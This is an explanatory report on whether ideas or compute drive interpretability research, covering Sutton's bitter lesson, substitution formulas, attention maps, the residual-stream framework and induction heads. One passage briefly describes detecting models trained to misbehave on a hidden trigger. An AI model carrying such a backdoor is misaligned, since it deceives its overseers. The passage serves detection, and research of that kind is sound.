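# Ideas and compute as drivers of progress in neural network interpretability

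## Ideas and compute as inputs to research, and the bitter lesson

Interpretability is research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, so engineers can build a working system without knowing how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the algorithm that the weights implement.

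Interpretability research needs ideas, such as a new guess about which parts of a network to study or a new way to test that guess. It also needs compute, the arithmetic operations used to train and run models, including the models that researchers use as tools. People disagree about which of the two has been in such short supply that more of the other adds little.

The disagreement matters in practice because it affects whether more spending would improve interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that the gap may widen as models grow. If compute drives interpretability, money can speed it up, and AI companies are already spending heavily. One estimate that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Economics of Recursive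 Self-Improvement* has the total supply of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold a year. If ideas drive interpretability, the same spending makes models larger without explaining them much better. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field's methods need "both conceptual and practical improvements", which is surely right but leaves open how much of each is needed.

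### What a transformer computes

Most of this research is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors at any stage are called the network's activations.

Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes a weight for every position it can see, takes a weighted mixture of what it reads there, and adds the result to the vector at its own position. The second part is the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. It computes

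W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplying by W₁ usually gives a much longer list of numbers than h, and each entry in that longer list is a neuron. Multiplying by W₂ brings the list back to the original length, and the block adds the result to the vector.

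After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which measures how badly the network predicts, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the average loss.

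Interpretability researchers describe what they find in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers often treat it as a direction in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues also require that the feature's activity predict the presence of the property, and that changing this activity change the network's behaviour accordingly. Their example is a single neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere. Turning it up or down shifts the output towards or away from blue things. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as attention heads, MLP blocks or features, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

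Reverse engineering a neural network uses both ideas and compute at every stage. Sharkey and colleagues divide the process into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers have to decide what would count as a part, and then a computer can produce thousands of candidate parts and run the tests.

### Sutton's argument

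Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin.

Sutton attributes this to the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers tend to plan as though the computation available to them will stay constant, in which case building in human knowledge of the problem is almost the only way to improve performance. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge.

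Sutton gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods built on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, and that effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale, together with learning from self-play.
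- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods using hidden Markov models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- **Computer vision.** Early methods looked for edges, for "generalized cylinders" or for hand-designed image features. Modern networks keep only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few kinds of invariance.

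Sutton sees the same pattern in each of these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps in the short run and is satisfying to them. Later this stops helping and can get in the way, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales computation through search and learning. Sutton regards search and learning as the two families of methods that can use more computation without apparent limit.

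Sutton objects only to ideas that build the researcher's own account of how to solve a problem into the solution. He credits the change in speech recognition to massive computation becoming available, and adds that "a means was found to put it to good use". Finding ways to use computation took good ideas, such as hidden Markov models, self-play and convolution. Sutton's essay is also about building capable systems, so applying its lesson to explaining systems requires a further argument.

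The historical cases are less clear-cut than the essay suggests. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, evaluated up to about 200 million positions per second, but judged them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert knowledge. One rule, about how much a rook is worth when a pawn partly blocks its path, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid and guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a pure self-play system would have lost badly to it in 1997. He also objects that the essay's "ultimately" has no date. Researchers would need quite different plans depending on whether the lesson comes true in five years or a hundred. This objection seems right, and it matters a good deal for interpretability if the explanations have to arrive while the models are still in use.

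### Two readings

People cite the essay for two different claims. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading, that scale is all you need, from a "soft" one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. In the ICLR blog post of the same title, Rogers doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously hold the hard reading.

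Rogers then asks whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton clearly meant the knowledge of the researchers who build the system. Large language models contain little of that, but they learn from an enormous amount of human-written text. Sutton acknowledged this in a September 2025 podcast interview, calling the models a way of using massive computation and also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". In chess and Go, a program can generate unlimited data by playing itself. Text can't be generated this way, so Rogers thinks games are a poor analogy for language.

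Measurements of progress in language modelling also count against the strong reading. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, at a range of small sizes and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If scale were all that mattered, the choice of design should have made little difference, and the difference should not have grown as the target got harder. By contrast, the changes made to transformers after 2017 gave about the same modest saving at every size.

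Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the amounts of compute in use in 2023. By that estimate, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale: the move to transformers, and a better balance between model size and quantity of training data. The percentage depends heavily on the extrapolation, since the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters. But the widening gap between the two designs appears in the experiments themselves. It fits the weak reading well, since the transformer is a general method that makes better use of computation. It also makes it hard to divide the credit between the idea and the compute, because each made the other more valuable.

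### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a standard way to describe inputs that depend on each other. Two inputs are complements when plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes when it can. Let I stand for ideas, C for compute and Y for research progress, and give the two inputs equal weight:

Y = (0.5 I^r + 0.5 C^r)^(1/r)

The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements when r is below zero and substitutes when r is between zero and one. We start with one unit of each, which gives Y = 1 for any r, and then raise compute a hundredfold.

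| Ideas (I) | Compute (C) | Progress when r = −1 | Progress when r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.92 | 32.57 |

With r = −1, multiplying compute by 100 does not quite double progress, and adding more can never raise progress above 2, because the term for ideas stays at one half. Doubling ideas at that point nearly doubles progress again, so ideas are the binding input. With r = 0.5, the same increase in compute multiplies progress by about 30, and then doubling ideas adds less than 8%.

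The same formula appears in a debate about AI research as a whole, where the worry is instead that too little compute will limit progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, holds compute fixed and lets the supply of artificial researchers grow without limit. The ceiling is again 2 when r is −1, but it is about 32 when r is −0.2, so a modest difference in r greatly changes the forecast. Forethought thinks the most likely value for AI research is between −0.2 and 0, and stresses that economists estimated the lower values in other industries, over a far narrower range of inputs.

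Direct evidence from AI laboratories has not settled the value of r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine how the ratio of research compute to staff moved as their relative prices changed. They report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. With their first model they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, or r of about 0.6. Their second model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. With it they estimated an elasticity statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at exactly zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

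Both results rest on the rough assumption that every laboratory in every year spent one third as much compute on research as on training. Whitfill and Wu say that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both of them, called the findings inconclusive. They suggest that the ideal test would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper test would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Heads of interpretability teams could answer the same questions.

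The formula is of limited help with interpretability for two reasons. First, these estimates count researchers, not ideas, and a hundred researchers can share one mistaken picture of how a network works. Second, an idea may do more than add to I. Forethought takes from the economist Charles Jones the suggestion that inputs look like strict complements in the short run, because it takes time to invent ways of working that exploit whichever input has become plentiful. Inventing such a way of working raises r. For example, a method that let a computer do a slow manual inspection a million times would make compute valuable where it had been nearly useless.

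### Three questions for each episode

Nobody has a price series for ideas, so the evidence about interpretability has to come from its history. Each episode below is assessed with the same three questions, which were devised for this report and do not come from Sutton or the economists.

1. Was the compute that the result needed available well before the result?
2. Had more compute on the older method failed?
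3. Could a wider automated search have found the idea?

If a result came several years after the hardware it needed, that suggests something other than compute was missing. However, nobody could explain a behaviour of large transformers before somebody had trained one, so compute can be essential even when the analysis itself would run on a laptop. The kind of hardware matters as well as the amount of compute. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, and that good ideas have looked like failures because they didn't suit them. Some ideas also come too early. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has long argued for the power of scale, recalls in *scaling hypothesis revisited* papers that "were onto the right things", such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the data and compute to make them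 work.

The second question is the closest thing to an experiment in the historical record, because the method stays fixed while compute rises. If researchers used ten or a hundred times more compute on the old approach and learned little, the missing piece was probably an idea. The result is often in between. The LSTM, for example, kept improving with more compute but fell further behind the transformer. If nobody tried scaling the old approach, the question has no answer, and the lack of a test doesn't show that more compute would have failed.

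The third question is the most speculative and matters most for Sutton's argument. An idea may have been scarce at the time even though compute could have supplied it. A search needs a set of candidates that includes the right one, and a way to score candidates so that the right one can be identified. In chess, the candidates are the legal moves and the score is the result of the game. A good explanation of a network is harder to score, partly because a person has to understand it. Search can also use compute poorly. Branwen once hoped that automated search over network designs would remove the need for human experts, but later judged that work a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. The answer can also change over time, because a search that was impractical in 2021 may be practical for the AI research agents of 2026, which plan and run experiments with little human direction.

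All three answers depend on judgments made after the event. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes how people fail to realise how much learning an outcome has changed their view of the world, so the outcome seems more likely than it did beforehand. In the experiments in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, one group, judging with hindsight, put the likelihood of an outcome that had occurred at about 59%. When later asked to judge as if from before the event, the same people put it at about 49%.

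The effect may be less dependable than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful replication of Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment. A 1977 study by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to the present problem, since it examined how people judge the results of scientific experiments. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 people and a moderate effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

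Hindsight probably leads people to overstate the role of compute in the history of ideas. An insight that everyone now uses looks obvious, so it is easy to believe that any large enough search would have found it, or that only slow computers delayed it.

The choice of episodes causes a separate problem. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time. Famous results in interpretability are also a sample selected by outcome, because each had an idea good enough to publish and enough compute to carry it out. The sample mostly leaves out sound ideas that failed for lack of compute and expensive runs that produced no insight.

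Such a sample can still test whether something is a necessary condition. *Paired comparison and theory development considerations for case selection* notes that researchers running this kind of test should often pick cases by their outcome. For example, a single important result that needed almost no compute would show that large compute is not necessary for important results. But if every success in the sample had both ideas and compute, the sample cannot show which was scarce. Disappointing results are more useful than successes for that purpose, as are researchers' written expectations from before the results came in.

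## The residual-stream framework, 2021

Before 2021, most people who studied the inner workings of transformers looked at attention weights. The weights of one head on one sentence form a readable grid called an attention map.

### Attention maps and what they left out

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, collected attention maps for all 144 heads of BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They treated each head as a crude parser that linked each word to whichever other word got the most attention. One head connected direct objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word two places to the left. This was striking because nobody had taught BERT any grammar. But across all grammatical relations, the best single head scored only 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% for always guessing the next word.

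The attention maps were also easy to misread, because a large attention weight could have almost no effect on the model's output. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention went to a separator marker with no content of its own. Clark and colleagues estimated that changing this attention would barely alter the output, and they guessed that a head attends to the marker by default when its function doesn't apply to a word.

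Jain and Wallace (2019) had already tested the general worry in *Attention is not Explanation*. They trained text classifiers with an attention layer on top of an LSTM, then searched for different attention weights that would give the same answer, and very often found them. For one negative film review, the trained model put heavy weight on "waste", but invented weights that favoured "was" gave essentially the same score. The learned weights also agreed poorly with a standard measure of how much each word affects the output. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement.

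Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the result depends on what counts as an explanation. In their view attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding an alternative does not refute it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. To test the learned weights, they copied them into a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.905 with the copied weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the original ones.

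Wiegreffe and Pinter make the stronger argument about the invented weights. However, they accepted that the correlations were poor, and neither side had tested a transformer, which has many layers of attention rather than the single layer in these classifiers.

A year later, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raised a more useful objection, that an analysis of the weights alone ignores the vectors they scale. A head moves a vector, scaled by the weight, from one position to another, so even a large weight moves very little if the vector is close to zero. The paper proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, which shows how much a head moves but not what it moves or how this affects the prediction. Meanwhile, researchers kept identifying new types of heads, and *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reviewed dozens of findings about which heads track which grammatical relations.

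### Networks as sums

Another line of work started from the fact that some networks add each layer's output to a running total. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers of this kind, in which block number i computes

y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1})

They substituted each equation into the next. With two blocks the result is

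y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))

Data can pass through each block or skip it, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output. When Veit and colleagues deleted single blocks from a trained 54-block network, accuracy hardly changed in most cases, because many paths remained. Deleting any layer from an older design without skip connections reduced accuracy to chance, because it broke the only path. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks removed more than 99.9% of the paths, but the error rate was still only around 0.2.

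These paths are not separate terms, so they can't be read one at a time. The last term above applies f_2 to a sum, and because f_2 is nonlinear, the term doesn't split into one piece for y_0 and another for f_1(y_0). A network can be read path by path only if its components are linear, or become linear once something else is held fixed.

Transformers also keep a running total, and in *interpreting GPT* (2020) the blogger nostalgebraist described a simple way to look at it, called the "logit lens". The largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, carries a vector of 1,600 numbers at each position through 48 layers. At the end it multiplies the vector by a matrix that gives a score to each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The logit lens applies that last step to vectors from the middle of the network. The early layers often gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and later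 layers gradually approached the final answer. In a sentence that should repeat the word "plasma", the right prediction appeared only in the last few layers.

According to the post, the lens works on GPT-2 because each layer only adds a correction to what is already there, so the vectors tend to keep the same coordinates throughout. In principle, a network could instead scramble its vectors at every layer and unscramble them at the end, and then the lens would show nothing. The method needed no training, just an extra matrix multiplication per layer on a model that OpenAI had already released.

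### One shared vector

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic went further in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They called the running total the residual stream and argued that, because it is a sum, it is better to take it apart and follow each contribution to the output than to study the stream itself.

At any layer, the stream at one position equals the vector for the original token plus everything that attention heads and MLP blocks have added up to that layer. Each component multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, then multiplies its output by another matrix and adds the result back. Because components only add to the stream, a contribution made in layer 2 is still there in layer 20 unless a component in between cancels it.

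Any two layers are therefore directly connected, however far apart they are. If an early layer writes with the matrix W_out and a later one reads with W_in, the product W_in W_out describes how strongly the later layer responds to each thing the early one computed. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They also point out that the individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

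### Where a head looks and what it copies

Programmers usually describe an attention head with four matrices. Let x_j be the stream at position j, and let A_ij be the attention that position i pays to position j. The head computes a value vector W_V x_j for every position, averages these using the weights A_ij, and multiplies the average by W_O. Written as one step, its contribution at position i is

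Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

The attention weights come from queries W_Q x_i and keys W_K x_j. The score for each pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, which equals

x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

A function called softmax then turns the scores at each position into positive weights that sum to one.

So the four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K determines which positions the head attends to, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it copies from them and how that changes the stream at the position it writes to. Elhage and colleagues call these computations the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. An attention map shows the result of the QK circuit but leaves out the OV circuit.

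The algebra is elementary, but nobody writes transformer code this way because the product of W_O and W_V is much larger than the two matrices kept separate. In a typical model from the paper, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head works with 64, so the two matrices together contain about 98,000 numbers, while their product contains about 590,000. Elhage and colleagues say that running a model in this form would be "horribly inefficient". People had mostly been reading the efficient form, which hides the structure.

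### Models with no layers and one layer

The simplest case has no layers at all. A matrix W_E turns the current token into a vector, and a matrix W_U turns that vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token:

logits = W_U W_E t

Here t is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the current token. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to its logit.

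This model predicts from the current token alone, so its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each next token matches how often that token follows the current one. The entry of W_U W_E for a pair of tokens should therefore be close to the logarithm of that frequency, up to a constant for each current token. The match is only approximate because vectors of 768 numbers can't store an arbitrary table for 50,000 × 50,000 pairs. W_U W_E also appears in every larger transformer, as the path that skips all the layers. Elhage and colleagues find that in these models it often stores pairs that no general rule would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

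Now add one layer of attention heads and no MLP block. The stream at position i becomes W_E t_i plus the contributions of the heads, and multiplying everything by W_U gives

logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W^h_OV W_E) t_j

where h runs over the heads and j over the current and earlier positions. This is the path expansion. With twelve heads it has thirteen terms, one for the direct path and one for each head. The attention weights in it depend on the tokens in a similar way, since the score for a pair of positions is t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W^h_QK W_E) t_j.

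The derivation is exact except that it leaves out position information, constant terms and a rescaling step called layer normalisation. It succeeds where the expansion for image networks did not. If someone runs the model once to record the attention weights, then again with those weights held fixed, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so the terms separate.

Every matrix in the formula now has tokens on both sides. For each head, one table gives the attention score from a current token to an earlier one, and another gives the effect of that earlier token on the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call the combination of earlier, current and predicted tokens a skip-trigram. In one of their examples, the name "Ralph" appears in a text and then appears again without a space in front, so the tokeniser splits the second occurrence into "R" and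 "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to the full name and raise the score of "alph". These models used attention mainly for this kind of copying. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a model were mostly copying, although Elhage and colleagues weren't sure that the measure captured everything they meant by copying.

### An error that follows from the algebra

A head's effect on a skip-trigram is the product of two numbers, one that depends on the earlier and current tokens and one that depends on the earlier and predicted tokens. As a result, Elhage and colleagues note, a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

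For example, a hypothetical head adds 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay" when it gives its full attention to "keep". It gives "keep" 0.8 of its attention when the current token is "in", and 0.5 when the current token is "at".

| Current token | Attention to "keep" | Added to logit of "mind" | Added to logit of "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| at | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

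The head helps with both real phrases, but it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Adding 2.4 to the logit for "bay" makes it about eleven times as likely, relative to a word the head leaves alone. Changing the numbers doesn't fix the errors, because to get rid of "keep in bay", the head would have to either ignore "keep" when the current word is "in", which loses "keep in mind", or stop promoting "bay", which loses "keep at bay".

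The rest of the model can only partly compensate. The direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, whether or not "keep" came earlier. A second head could take over one of the phrases, but a model with only twelve heads has a great many phrases to cover. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in their trained models and thought the trade-off was worthwhile for the model overall, though they didn't measure how much the errors raised the loss. Someone who saw only the output "keep in bay" would be unlikely to guess that the model made this mistake because it had learned "keep at bay".

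This is a real explanation derived from the weights alone, but the expanded OV table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, who knows what the algorithm is but can't keep all of it in mind at once.

### Ideas or compute?

The models were tiny, with zero, one or two layers and no MLP blocks. Each layer typically had twelve heads of 64 dimensions, or about 2.4 million weights. GPT-3, by comparison, has 96 layers. The compute needed to train and analyse such small models was available well before December 2021, since BERT, with twelve times as many heads as the one-layer model, was already a standard object of study in 2019. Elhage and colleagues advise readers to keep the large matrices in factored form, which lets some of the analysis run almost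 instantly on an ordinary CPU with the right algorithm.

That settles what it took to demonstrate the framework, but thinking of it may have taken more. Elhage and colleagues write that experiments on large models informed their work. They had a software tool for inspecting models of any size, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had contributed to the systems that trained those models. We can't tell from the paper whether a graduate student with one graphics card would have thought of the framework too.

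Nobody cleanly tested whether more compute would have overcome the older method's limits, but most of the answer follows from the algebra. Two heads can have identical attention maps while one raises the score of the token it attends to and the other lowers it, so no number of attention maps would tell them apart. Researchers could have used compute to switch heads off one by one and measure how much performance dropped, which would have distinguished these two heads without explaining how either one worked.

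A wide automated search could easily have generated the framework, since it is a rearrangement of a known formula. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematics was not new. As their most striking example, they cite *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), which had split attention networks into paths nine months earlier. That paper examined why the vectors at different positions become more and more alike when a network consists only of attention, which did not require looking for readable tables. Scoring the framework would have been the difficult part of a search. A search that rewarded efficient code would have discarded this form, and in 2021 a search that rewarded clarity would have needed a person to judge the candidates.

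So the episode favours ideas over compute, but the idea was modest. The logit lens, the work on weighted vectors and the path decomposition had each reached part of it within two years, which suggests that someone else would soon have combined them. The idea also created a new use for compute. Once a head is written as a table of token pairs, a program can search billions of entries for the largest, a task that didn't exist while researchers were reading attention maps. Such a change raises r in the economists' formula above.

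### What it left out, and what lasted

The path expansion stops at MLP blocks because they are nonlinear. The formula can describe what feeds into a neuron and what its output does afterwards, but it can't be expanded through the neuron itself. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and the framework could explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLP blocks. Elhage and colleagues called this a major weakness. They had little success with the obvious next step, which was to interpret neurons one at a time. Later work on superposition tried to explain why.

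Depth is a problem even without MLP blocks. With two layers, a head can use what an earlier head wrote, which is how Elhage and colleagues came to describe induction heads. But each layer of twelve heads multiplies the number of paths through the heads by thirteen, so there are 169 paths with two layers and about 23 trillion with twelve. The expansion is still correct at that size, but it is too long for anyone to read. Heads may also be the wrong units, since Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a single head, like a single neuron, can respond to several unrelated things.

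The idea of a shared stream has lasted better than the complete tables. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call it central to mechanistic interpretability because it lets researchers divide a model's computation into contributions that add up. Researchers also know where to look, since everything one layer passes to a later one goes through the stream. One safety experiment they describe used models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Researchers subtracted the stream's average value on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set and used the resulting direction as a detector. It separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly (AUROC above 99%), although the prompts used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

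The logit lens fails on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) fixed this by training a small correction for each layer. The training rewards agreement with the model's final output, so Barez and colleagues warn that the corrected lens may skip intermediate steps, which are often what a researcher wants to see. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, of 2026 also decodes the stream, but it estimates how the stream's current contents will affect later outputs. *On residual network depth* (2025) continues the work on sums of paths and builds directly on the 2016 analysis of image networks.

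## Induction heads, 2021–2022

Elhage and colleagues trained attention-only models with two layers and found heads that could continue a sequence from earlier in the same text, even a sequence of random tokens. No head in their one-layer models could do this. They named these heads induction heads. If the tokens A B occur in a text and A occurs again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

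### How an induction head works

Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" near the beginning and later reaches "Mrs" again. The tokeniser splits the surname, so the token after the first "Mrs" is "D". Two heads in different layers produce the prediction:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at every position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into the residual stream. The position of the first "D" now holds its own token and a record that "Mrs" came before it.
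2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" compares the current token with the record of the preceding token at every earlier position. It finds a match at "D" and attends there.
3. The induction head copies "D" from that position and raises its logit.

After "D", the same steps predict the next piece of the name, so the pair of heads can reproduce a whole repeated passage.

The algebra of the residual-stream framework explains why this takes two layers. In the first layer, the attention score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions. A one-layer model could learn that "Mrs" should attend to "D", but it would then do so in every text, whether or not "D" had followed "Mrs" there. A previous-token head adds W_OV W_E t_{j−1} to the stream at position j, where W_OV is that head's own output-value matrix. In the second layer, the score between a current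 position i and an earlier position j therefore gains a term

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E) t_{j−1}

If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens, the head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token. This rule doesn't use a table of particular word pairs, so it works for any A and B.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier head attends to the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This method also needs two layers.

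### From a small circuit to a general claim

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than early ones because they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues called this improvement in-context learning and measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. They proposed that induction heads cause most of it in transformers of any size. In large models, the heads would do this by matching tokens that are similar in meaning or function, not just identical ones.

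Testing this required a way to recognise induction heads in models whose weights nobody could interpret. Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by their behaviour. They made a sequence of 25 random tokens, repeated it four times, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current token in earlier repeats. A second score measured whether the head raised the logit of the token it attended to. Random tokens matter because a model can't predict them from phrases it memorised in training.

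They applied the scores to 34 models. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, half with MLP blocks and half without. Six were full-scale models that Anthropic already used for other projects, ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The rest were small models trained on different data or with a modified architecture, plus controls. They had 200 training snapshots for each of the twelve small models and 14 or 15 for each full-scale model.

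In-context learning appeared abruptly in every model with more than one layer. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. After a short window it was about 0.4 nats lower, which means the model gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability, on a geometric average, at position 500 as at position 50. In the large models, the window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

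The change also caused the errors expected from this mechanism. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing repeated uses of "Dursley" but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

### Why the evidence was weaker for large models

Two things that appear together may have a common cause. For example, the window could be the time when a model first learns to combine heads across layers, which would allow induction heads and many other mechanisms to form at once. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility and ran two kinds of experiment that bear on it.

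The first changed the architecture. An induction head needs the key at position j to contain information about the token before it, so they replaced each key k_j with

s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

where s is a number between zero and one that training sets for each head. This lets a single layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models with the change now went through the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual.

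The second experiment removed, or ablated, heads one at a time by setting each head's output to zero while holding all the attention weights at their recorded values. As in the path expansion, fixing the attention weights makes an attention-only model essentially linear, so this measures a head's contribution fairly directly. Almost all the in-context learning in the small attention-only models came from induction heads.

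Olsson and colleagues presented six arguments and graded how well each supports the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning. A dash means they gave no grade.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
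| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The weights show how the heads work | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Measurements look alike in small and large models | – | – | Analogy |

The fourth argument relies on a few examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the matching word when the model translated between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but they don't show how much of a large model's in-context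 learning these heads account for.

Ablations in large models have no grade partly because they take so much compute. The compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33, because a larger model has more heads and each test takes more compute. The largest full-scale model is a thousand times the size of the smallest, so ablating all its heads takes about ten thousand times as much compute. Having only 14 or 15 snapshots also made it harder to tell whether two changes happened at the same moment. More compute would not have removed a third problem. MLP blocks are nonlinear, so removing a head can disrupt later neurons that never depended on it for anything important, or have little effect because another head compensates.

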